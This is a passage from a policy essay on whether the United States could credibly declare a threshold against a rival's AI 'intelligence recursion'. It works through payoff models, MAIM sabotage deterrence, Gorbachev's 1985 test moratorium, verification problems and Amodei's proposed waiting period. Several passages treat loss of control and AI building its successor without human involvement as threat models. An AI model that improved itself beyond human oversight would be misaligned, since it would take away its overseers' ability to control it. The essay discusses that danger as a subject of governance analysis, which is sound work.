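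Waiting to declare would be riskier with an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja report that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence, while one of their critics, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days to weeks. If Abecassis is right, a leader that had already crossed the threshold might no longer need one. If the longer estimates are right, it would be announcing a ban while its rival had the most to fear and still had time to attack. A rival that expected such an announcement would also have a reason to start its own recursion first.

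A common limit is easier to accept when neither side knows who will lead. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that people have more reason to choose a fair rule when they cannot tell how it will affect them, a condition they called the "veil of uncertainty." Suppose a government in the model thinks it will be the leader with probability p when the line comes within reach. Its expected K is 60p + 10(1 − p), and self-binding is worthwhile if s exceeds 0.5p. A government certain to lead needs s above 0.5, as before, but one that thinks its chances are even needs s above 0.25.

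The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in 1967, when they agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit before either had stationed any there. There is less time for such a bargain on AI, because the labs are already close and American officials think they know who is ahead. Measures that lengthen the American lead, such as the tighter chip controls Dario Amodei wants, make a short pause easier, as he argues, but they also make officials more confident of winning and so less interested in a permanent limit.

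### Gorbachev's moratorium

A trailing state once made roughly the offer that the model recommends. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all its nuclear tests and invited the United States to join it. Gorbachev made no threats, so any American response would have been to his example.

The United States and the Soviet Union disputed which of them was behind, so each could present itself as the one that a halt in nuclear testing would leave behind. Gorbachev argued that without tests neither side could upgrade its weapons (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*, 1986). That would have held back the Americans in particular, who wanted tests for "Star Wars", President Reagan's planned missile defence in space. American officials said they needed to test to close a weapons gap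 with the Soviet Union, and that Moscow had offered a moratorium only because it had just finished a round of tests (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites*). The White House spokesman Larry Speakes cited "rapid gains" in Soviet weapons (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Extend A-Test Ban*).

In December 1985 Gorbachev offered to let inspectors visit Soviet test sites if the United States joined the moratorium. The White House welcomed the inspections but refused to join. In March 1986 it said that a moratorium was not in American security interests, because the country needed a moderate level of testing to keep its weapons reliable (Reagan Library, 1986). It wanted to improve the verification of existing treaties first, and invited Soviet experts to watch a test in Nevada. It had earlier called a complete ban a long-term aim that depended on deep arms cuts and a smaller role for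 nuclear deterrence (Reagan Library, 1985). Better verification alone would not have persuaded Washington to join, because Reagan's officials valued the tests themselves.

Gorbachev extended the Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing three times even though Reagan refused to join it. FBIS (1986), the American government service that monitored foreign media, judged that Gorbachev was mainly addressing West European and American critics of Reagan's refusal. A secret Soviet note from December 1986, published by the Wilson Center as *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), supports that reading. In it, senior officials told the Communist Party's Central Committee that the moratorium had had "great importance in political terms" despite the American refusal. But the United States had carried out 23 tests in the meantime, and the officials warned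 that holding back any longer might harm Soviet security.

They proposed to keep the political gain while ending the restraint. The Soviet Union would resume testing only after the first American test of 1987, at about its earlier rate, and would stop again whenever Washington did. They chose the broadcast date to suit Western newspapers, which ran their fullest analysis at the end of the week. The accompanying draft order, the Wilson Center's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee Resolution* (1986), assigned the party's propaganda department to support the decision abroad.

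The United States tested in early February 1987, and the Soviet Union followed later that month, after 19 months without a test. During those months, by the Soviet count, the United States carried out 26 explosions. "The button which controls our test ranges is over there in Washington," a Soviet defence ministry spokesman said, according to Los Angeles Times' *A-Test Not Part of Series* (1987). Gorbachev still called the moratorium a success, because it showed that a total ban was possible and that the two sides could verify it. That September both governments agreed to open full-scale talks on ending tests, as Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium* reports. But the United States kept testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

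Although s was close to zero for 19 months, the Soviet leadership still thought it had gained. The model leaves out that gain because it includes only the rival's response, not the approval of everyone else. A trailing state can benefit for a while from a limit that its rival refuses, until the rival's progress starts to worry the trailing state's generals.

China could make a similar promise about recursion but has not. That counts against the model's prediction about trailing states, or at least against setting China's K at only 10. Beijing has built its growth plans on AI and hopes to catch up with the United States, so it may see a limit on recursion as giving up the chance to lead. Chinese officials also have little reason to expect Washington to match a promise, although Gorbachev had hardly more reason to expect that when he made his.

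### What American officials have said

President Trump has given much the same reason each time he has refused limits on AI. ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that when a reporter in Ireland asked him on 13 September whether the AI industry should slow down, he said the United States was leading China and "I want to keep it that way." He said "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quotes him as saying that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT".

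By November Trump had softened a little. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" to China, where he said companies faced no comparable rules (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). His claim is too broad, because China has required security assessments for many public AI services since 2023, but he is right that Beijing has no rule of the kind that matters here, one limiting how far or how fast its labs may go.

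Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considers falling behind even more harmful. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). Suppose an official agrees and thinks that stopping American labs would let China pull away. His K is then at least 100. He would need to be certain that China would stop too (s = 0.9) just to break even, so almost any expectation of reciprocity would be too weak.

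House Speaker Mike Johnson left more room for a reciprocal halt. On 13 September he said Congress must resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China", but he also thought that Trump and Xi needed to "make commitments to one another" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). His objection applies to a halt that only American labs observe, but not necessarily to a promise that they will stop for as long as Chinese labs do. In the model, the leader making such a promise would lose 60 only when it was also receiving 100. However, each side would wait for the other to stop first, and neither can yet see inside the other's labs.

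Others think reciprocity is more likely. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, told the Associated Press that if Chinese developers reached the same conclusions, it "should be easy to cooperate" on slowing down. The leading House Democrat, Hakeem Jeffries, also wanted action to slow development, so a different Congress or president might weigh the drawbacks differently.

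The three Republican officials talked about losing the race, and none objected that a limit would expose the country to a charge of hypocrisy. Seth reports that in June Bessent promised retaliation against any attempt to "weaponise supply chains", although Washington restricts China's access to chips, which suggests that hypocrisy would not have held him back. These are public remarks in an election year and may differ from what the officials say in private, but they point to K as the obstacle and to a very low estimate of s.

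### Why a leader might prefer to be vague

Strategic ambiguity gives a leading state some deterrence while reducing H, because nobody can prove that an American lab has crossed a line whose exact position is unknown. It also reduces a, because the rival is less sure what it must not do. If vagueness halves a to 0.05 and cuts H from 10 to 2, the state gains 3 points from a vague bare threat, compared with nothing from a clear one.

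Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguity for a different reason. Responding to critics such as Wildeford, who think MAIM cannot work without clear lines, they argue that deterrence means shaping a rival's sense of risk, and that precise thresholds are only one way to do that. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Laws also work with loose words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja call tax law, which mostly avoids such words, particularly fragile.

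They do think threatening sabotage over "AGI" would be too vague to guide a rival, whereas a recursion is specific enough to discourage. Regular talks could then make the line clearer, and if talks failed, a first small act of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

The cyber example is weaker here than it looks, because American hackers are not shutting down Chinese power grids. The generals can leave their line blurred without anyone asking whether their own side has crossed it. A vague line on recursion would cover the declarer's conduct as well as the rival's. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that Washington had kept the line vague to leave room for American labs, and they would discount any restraint that Washington claimed. Ambiguity makes hypocrisy less damaging to the declaring state, partly by removing its means of earning reciprocity.

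Uncertainty about the technology makes deliberate vagueness riskier. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies largely in the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody can tell how close anyone is and governments may miscalculate. In her paper's title, she proposes accelerating development to shorten that period. A leading state that agreed with her would not want to declare any limit.

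Hendrycks and Khoja add that a threat can be useful even if it does not stop a rival, because it might push the rival towards safer methods or force it to spend money protecting its datacentres. If they are right, a is larger than 0.1, so the leader gains more from a bare threat and has less reason to bind itself. If a threat alone raised the chance of restraint by 0.6, s could be no more than 0.4, and the leader could never gain enough from stopping its own labs to make up for the 60 it would lose.

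### Would deterrence slow the leader anyway?

In the model, Washington can avoid the loss from stopping American labs by saying nothing, but this may not hold under mutual deterrence. If China is ready to sabotage an American recursion, the United States may lose the project whether or not it has promised to give it up. If officials think there is an even chance of that, the expected loss from stopping voluntarily is 30, and self-binding is worthwhile once s exceeds 0.2. On this argument, deterrence slows the declaring state's development as well as its rival's, so a leader that understands its position should be more willing to accept a common limit.

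The argument depends on American officials believing in the threat, and they say little to suggest that they do. Trump and Bessent talk as if only American rules could end the country's lead. A government that expected sabotage would probably also press its labs harder to improve their security.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's, and their argument does not depend on a rival's ability to commit sabotage. By racing they mean putting speed ahead of everything else, which involves refusing to slow one's own labs and trying to slow the competitor's. A threshold against China that exempted American companies would fit that description.

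A simple payoff table, in which only the order of the numbers matters, shows the reasoning behind the race. If neither country races, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the table is wrong about AI. They argue that racing raises the risks of losing control of a system and of a frightened rival starting a preventive war, and that the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. They also argue that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, while cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, can make it less likely. In the model's terms, they think officials have set K too high and s too low. The claim about K is easier to support than the claim about s. Gorbachev's experience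 suggests that s can stay near zero for a long time, even when a government makes a visible sacrifice and offers inspections.

A model by the finance scholar David Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), leads to the opposite conclusion about restraint, even if the danger is enormous. In the model, two players must each decide when to deploy a powerful AI. The first to succeed takes nearly everything, but a failure ruins both.

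A simplified example shows why the danger does not stop them. Suppose winning is worth 100, and whoever deploys first has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000 to each player. Deploying first is worth 90 minus 100, or −10. Waiting while the rival deploys is worth −100, because the disaster is just as likely and there is no prize. Deploying first is therefore better by 90, even though its expected value is negative. If the disaster is worth −10,000 instead, the two figures become −910 and −1,000. The difference is still 90, because each player bears the same expected loss from the disaster in both cases.

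Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that this range grows as the disaster gets worse. He also expects that smaller accidents would not slow the race, because they leave the prize intact.

The result depends on the rival deploying if the first player waits. Tan says he models a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default, so in effect he sets s at zero. He contrasts this with an earlier model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which the players can still choose whether to race. There, if the expected harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first, mutual restraint becomes stable because neither side gains by breaking it. Whether the danger of AI helps a government declare a limit therefore depends on whether it thinks the rival could still choose not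 to race. In public, Trump and Bessent treat China as a competitor that will not stop.

Even in Tan's race, a cost that falls only on the player who deploys still counts against deploying. He therefore proposes making developers privately liable for disasters, and sharing the winner's prize so that coming second is less bad. The cost of sabotage would also fall only on the racer, so by the same logic a credible threat of it could restrain a rival unmoved by warnings of a common catastrophe. But the threat would restrain the leading state only if the rival could make it too, and leading states do not want to encourage that form of reciprocity.

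## Can a threshold be worded so that it restrains a rival and survives the hypocrisy charge?

A government that wants to stop a rival's intelligence recursion without being called a hypocrite has several options. It can name the rival, describe conduct that it would not accept from anyone, or offer its own restraint in exchange for the rival's. It can also sign a rule together with the rival, deliver the warning in private, or bind its own labs by law before it asks anything of others. The table gives an invented example of each, in words an American president might use.

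| Design | Specimen declaration | What American labs would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Line naming the rival | "We will disable any Chinese project in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own." | Nothing |
| Line on conduct | "We will act against fully automated AI research in any country if it is secret, lacks tested safeguards or is closed to outside verification." | Admit inspectors and prove their safeguards, after which they could go ahead |
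| Conditional pledge | "No American lab will begin a recursion so long as no Chinese lab does, and we will stop a Chinese lab that begins one." | Stop short of a recursion for as long as Chinese labs do |
| Joint declaration | "China and the United States will each prevent recursions at home, and each may disable one that the other fails to stop." | Stop short, and risk Chinese sabotage if they do not |
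| Private warning | "If your labs begin a recursion we will disable it, and we will not discuss this in public." | Nothing that outsiders could check |
| Domestic rule first | "American labs must now wait 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next, and we will act against foreign labs that do not." | Wait, under inspection |

### Naming the rival

If a threshold names only China, American labs cannot violate it. But the president would still have to explain why the same research is acceptable in California. The best available explanation is Remler's argument from the party-state, which gives little support to a threshold on recursion.

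The exemption also weakens the threat. The strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that "one more step and I shoot" deters a man only if he believes he will be safe when he stops. Chinese labs that stopped while American labs carried on would not be safe, because the United States might gain the dominance that Hendrycks and his colleagues expect rivals to resist. One of MIRI's seven conditions for successful deterrence is that the threatened consequences must outweigh what the other side would gain by ignoring the threat. If American labs are racing, China's gain from ignoring the threat includes avoiding American dominance, so the president would need a much more frightening threat to get the same result.

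### Describing the conduct

A threshold that limits conduct applies to both countries in the same words. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a similar line in Beijing in 2024: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval." "Superintelligence Strategy," the paper that proposed MAIM, objects to a hurried, unilateral intelligence recursion, and a limit on conduct fits that objection too.

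It is hard to decide which conduct a threshold should cover. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 11 of whom worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet the researchers were divided on whether governments or companies should set "red lines", which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response. A forecaster at a nonprofit said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it.

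Suppose two governments set the line at a score on a test of research tasks. Anyone could check the score, but a model might pass because it is good at well-specified tasks, while people still choose every direction of research. Another model might fail and yet find an algorithm that sets off rapid progress. Labs would also learn to keep their models just below the required score. A line on "autonomous self-improvement" would describe the danger itself, but nobody could say exactly when a lab had crossed it.

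Some of the researchers accepted crude lines anyway. One who had left a leading company called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Others worried about timing, since an early line could block useful work and a late one would be useless. Several preferred mandatory reporting to any fixed limit. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the recent rise in automation. That rise has been gradual, though, which supports what the researchers said about definitions.

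Wildeford and Oscar Delaney call the gradual approach "salami slicing". If a lab advances in small enough steps, no single step seems worth a war. An unsigned reply beneath their article, written from the MAIM authors' side, says a recursion would be a recognisable event, probably lasting months. MIRI thinks waiting for such an event leaves almost no margin for error, because a state could quickly turn ordinary automated programming into a decisive advantage.

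The specimen's ban on secrecy would also apply to American labs. Officials in Beijing could reasonably call Anthropic's research secret, however safe it was, because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment. American labs could meet the condition only by admitting inspectors China trusted, and China would have to accept inspectors Washington trusted.

### Seeing into the other side's labs

A conditional pledge depends just as heavily on inspection. "We will not, so long as you do not" is about what happens on computers in the other country. If neither government can see this, each must guess whether the promise still holds. A false alarm ends the pledge or starts an attack, while a missed breach leaves the honest side holding back as its rival pulls ahead.

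Suppose both governments keep their word, but in any three months each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated. That figure is invented, and nobody knows the true rate. Over three years there are 24 chances for such a mistake, and the probability of avoiding all of them is 0.95 to the power of 24, or about 29 percent, so the pledge would probably collapse. Officials could make false alarms rarer by demanding stronger evidence before they reacted, but they would then take longer to notice a real breach.

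A state may find it hard to tell whether a rival has crossed an AI threshold. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the American political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies and satellites can follow chips and datacentres, but a better algorithm can move a lab forward without more of either. DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed much less infrastructure than its American counterparts, surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Labs also spread their work over many sites, and a breakthrough might come faster than analysts could interpret the signs.

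Arnold thinks Beijing could check an American promise more easily than Washington could check a Chinese one. Security at American labs is lax, while Chinese labs work under a state with few limits on domestic counterintelligence. Washington can learn something from the models that Chinese companies publish for anyone to download. But 17 of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems best at research for their own use, and published models would reveal little about those. American officials would therefore have more reason than Chinese officials to doubt the other side's conditional pledge.

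Arnold argues that more spying would not solve this, because an agent who learns enough to judge how close a rival is has probably learned something that helps his own side get there. Inspectors would pose a milder version of the same problem. One researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that getting people to verify compliance would be "a nightmare", and some others thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

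Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspection. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a breach that it could detect only through the inspections it is demanding. A state could avoid this problem by threatening broader targets, such as ordinary datacentres, but its rival would have good reason to treat that as blackmail.

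MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip-making or at the concentration of computing power in large datacentres. Outsiders can monitor those more easily, so a conditional pledge about them might last. But a limit on datacentres would stop a great deal of harmless work and restrict American companies first, and MIRI accepts that it would delay some of AI's other benefits. A president who accepted such a line would be hard to call a hypocrite, but he would be giving up far more than recursive self-improvement.

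### Agreeing in public or warning in private

A joint declaration by the United States and China answers the hypocrisy charge best, because China would have helped write the rule and both countries would have to follow it. An American declaration alone cannot bind China. But either government can veto the wording of a joint one, and wording that both accept tends to be loose.

The November understanding on human control of military decisions was loose enough for Bessent to describe it in two ways. A wider version may follow. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed the idea. A government could sign that and still permit a recursion, as long as a person could switch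 it off. On 30 November, Sam Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman made a more demanding proposal for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, with labs proving their safeguards before they pass each limit. They named no role for governments and no means of enforcement.

The specimen's clause letting each side disable the other's project is the one either leader seems least likely to sign, because it would give China written permission to attack an American company. Without that clause, the declaration would contain only two promises, and any threat to enforce them would have to come from outside it.

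A private warning avoids the hypocrisy charge for as long as it stays private, because the president has announced no standard that others could quote back at him. The political scientist Shuhei Kurizaki argued in 2007 that a secret threat can also work as well as a public one, because the other leader can back down without being humiliated at home. Washington could also show Beijing what it knew about a particular site, which it would not want to do in public.

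If the president gave the warning privately, nobody else would know if he failed to act, so he would have less to lose by bluffing. Chinese officials could also leak the warning when it suited them, perhaps just after an American lab announced a new step in automation. Washington would then face the hypocrisy charge without having prepared its allies or its own public. A private promise about American labs would also be worth little, because Beijing knows that the president has no quick legal way to keep it.

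### Binding American labs first

Congress could grant that power, and a president could then point to a rule that American labs already obeyed. Amodei outlined such a law on 30 November, in the second of his essays on pacing. He rejects a halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to reach advanced AI first.

Michael Parekh, a technology investor and former Goldman Sachs analyst, summarises much of the plan in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, not only when they released it. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would check models for dangers including biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. Officials could block a training run as well as a release, through a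 defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with almost as much access as employees, much as bank examiners work inside banks. Parekh calls the result close to a licence to train.

Amodei proposes a waiting period for recursive self-improvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. He says self-improvement ranges from AI that writes routine code, which labs have used for years, to AI that builds its successor with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks the latter may soon be possible and that any company would be wrong to do it. A wait suits this range because officials would only have to decide whether a model was much stronger than the last one, not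 when assistance becomes autonomy.

Someone inside the building would still have to count the days, which is the evaluators' job. Amodei has also changed his mind about how to pace the most advanced models in general. In September he suggested either limiting the computing power that labs spend on capabilities research or blocking models that reach a dangerous level without matching safeguards. He now prefers blocking models, because it rewards labs for making them safer. That makes sense at home, but a foreign government would find a model's abilities much harder to check than a datacentre's size.

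Anthropic has adopted a short version of the wait on its own. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving the capabilities of later ones. The period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about the risks of AI, estimates the resulting delay in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control, and nothing useful happens during the waits, they add only 84 days.

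By the same arithmetic, the waits that Amodei wants in law would total 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months. That is close to the extra year or two he hopes for but longer than the American lead of seven or eight months, so Chinese labs that did not wait would pass the American ones partway through. The real delay would be smaller, since labs could keep working with their older models, but a domestic rule could still last only for a limited time. Washington would have to persuade Beijing to adopt the rule, or lengthen the lead with chip controls, before American companies and voters lost patience.

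In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the total later passed 1,200. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to coordinate later rather than a slowdown now. The signatories wrote that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their letter therefore supports building the tools for a common limit more than it supports the United States adopting a limit first.

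Washington has shown that it can restrain American companies when it chooses to. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two of its strongest models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full rollout of a model. Both cases concerned access to finished models, and neither would have stopped a lab from using the same models for its own research.

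### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders were shaping the rules to shut out competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", particularly labs that sell a single family of models, but that they would fall heavily on the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. Sacks also objected to a proposed cutoff for safety rules at 10²⁵ training operations, because the leading models use about 100 times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

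He has a point about the paperwork. A start-up and a company worth more than a trillion dollars would pay similar amounts for an audit, and Anthropic competes with businesses that build on cheap open models. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the essay, so investors did not appear to expect the plan to hurt the company. Congress could answer much of the objection by raising the cutoff, and California's law already uses 10²⁶ operations. But some safety advocates would resist a higher cutoff, because people can download small models and strip out their safeguards.

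The hypocrisy charge applies much less to the waiting period. Only a company that had just trained a significantly stronger frontier model would have to wait, and its smaller competitors could use the time to catch up. A leader that wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to choose that rule unless it expected to stay ahead anyway.

In September, Sacks asked why the companies needed Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Häggström, who fears AI far more than Sacks does, makes nearly the same complaint. He thinks a company that believes it might destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its competitors do. The usual answer is that a lab that slows down alone only hands the lead to another. A law would solve that problem among American companies but not between countries. A president who accepted this excuse from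 the labs would have trouble rejecting it from Beijing.

The quarrel also matters abroad, because Chinese officials could quote Sacks if Washington later asked China to adopt the rule as a safety measure. Chinese commentators said in September that Amodei's warnings served his company's interests, and Sacks, one of the president's own advisers, has now said something similar.

There is no rule to copy yet. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed nothing. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses in January and are preparing a broad AI bill, but it would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

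### Would limits at home make the threat more believable?

MIRI reads MAIM as already including limits at home. The best argument for combining such limits with a threat is that they are evidence of the government's motive. A government that wants to win the race and a government that fears a recursion would both threaten to sabotage a rival's project, so Chinese officials cannot tell from the threat alone which one they face. Only the second would also give up months of its own research, and it would be more likely to carry out the threat.

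Restraint would also make it easier for a president to act, because he would avoid the loss of public support that Chow and Levin measured. It would also supply Schelling's missing assurance, since a Chinese lab that held back would no longer be clearing the way for an American one.

Amodei claims that leading by example works among companies. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for a company in the lead. This is his account of his own firm, and the pressure comes from engineers and customers who can go elsewhere. Beijing faces little of that pressure from Chinese engineers, so it would need another reason to copy an American rule.

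China might welcome the American wait without reciprocating, while its labs used the time to catch up. Reagan did much the same with Gorbachev's moratorium. Chinese officials might also conclude that a government willing to hold back its own companies would be unwilling to risk a war. Wildeford and Delaney warn that opponents at home could portray any concession as weakness and as giving in to blackmail.

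They also sketch the opposite strategy, in which the United States would harden its labs, hide its AI progress and commit itself to massive retaliation against any attack. This would keep open the chance of a decisive American victory, and they do not think it obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks clear lines and agreed steps of escalation. But a government that hid its progress could no longer object to secret research in China, and it could not show anyone that it was holding back.

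Restraint is convincing largely because a state gives something up, and the more it gives up, the more a rival can gain by ignoring it. A 14-day wait is about 6 percent of a lead of seven or eight months, so Beijing could gain little from it and would learn little about American intentions. A 90-day wait could use up about 40 percent of the lead. It would be much better evidence of sincerity, but it would also give a much larger advantage to a rival that did not reciprocate.

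Washington could limit the loss by starting with a short wait and lengthening it only as China matched each step. Congress could also pass a law that lapsed if a Chinese lab began a recursion, combining the domestic rule with a conditional pledge. Such a law would protect the American lead better than an open-ended promise, and Beijing could read the terms in advance. But a president would need evidence from inside a Chinese lab to use the clause honestly, and one who wanted to be free of the rule could claim to have that evidence without showing it to anyone.
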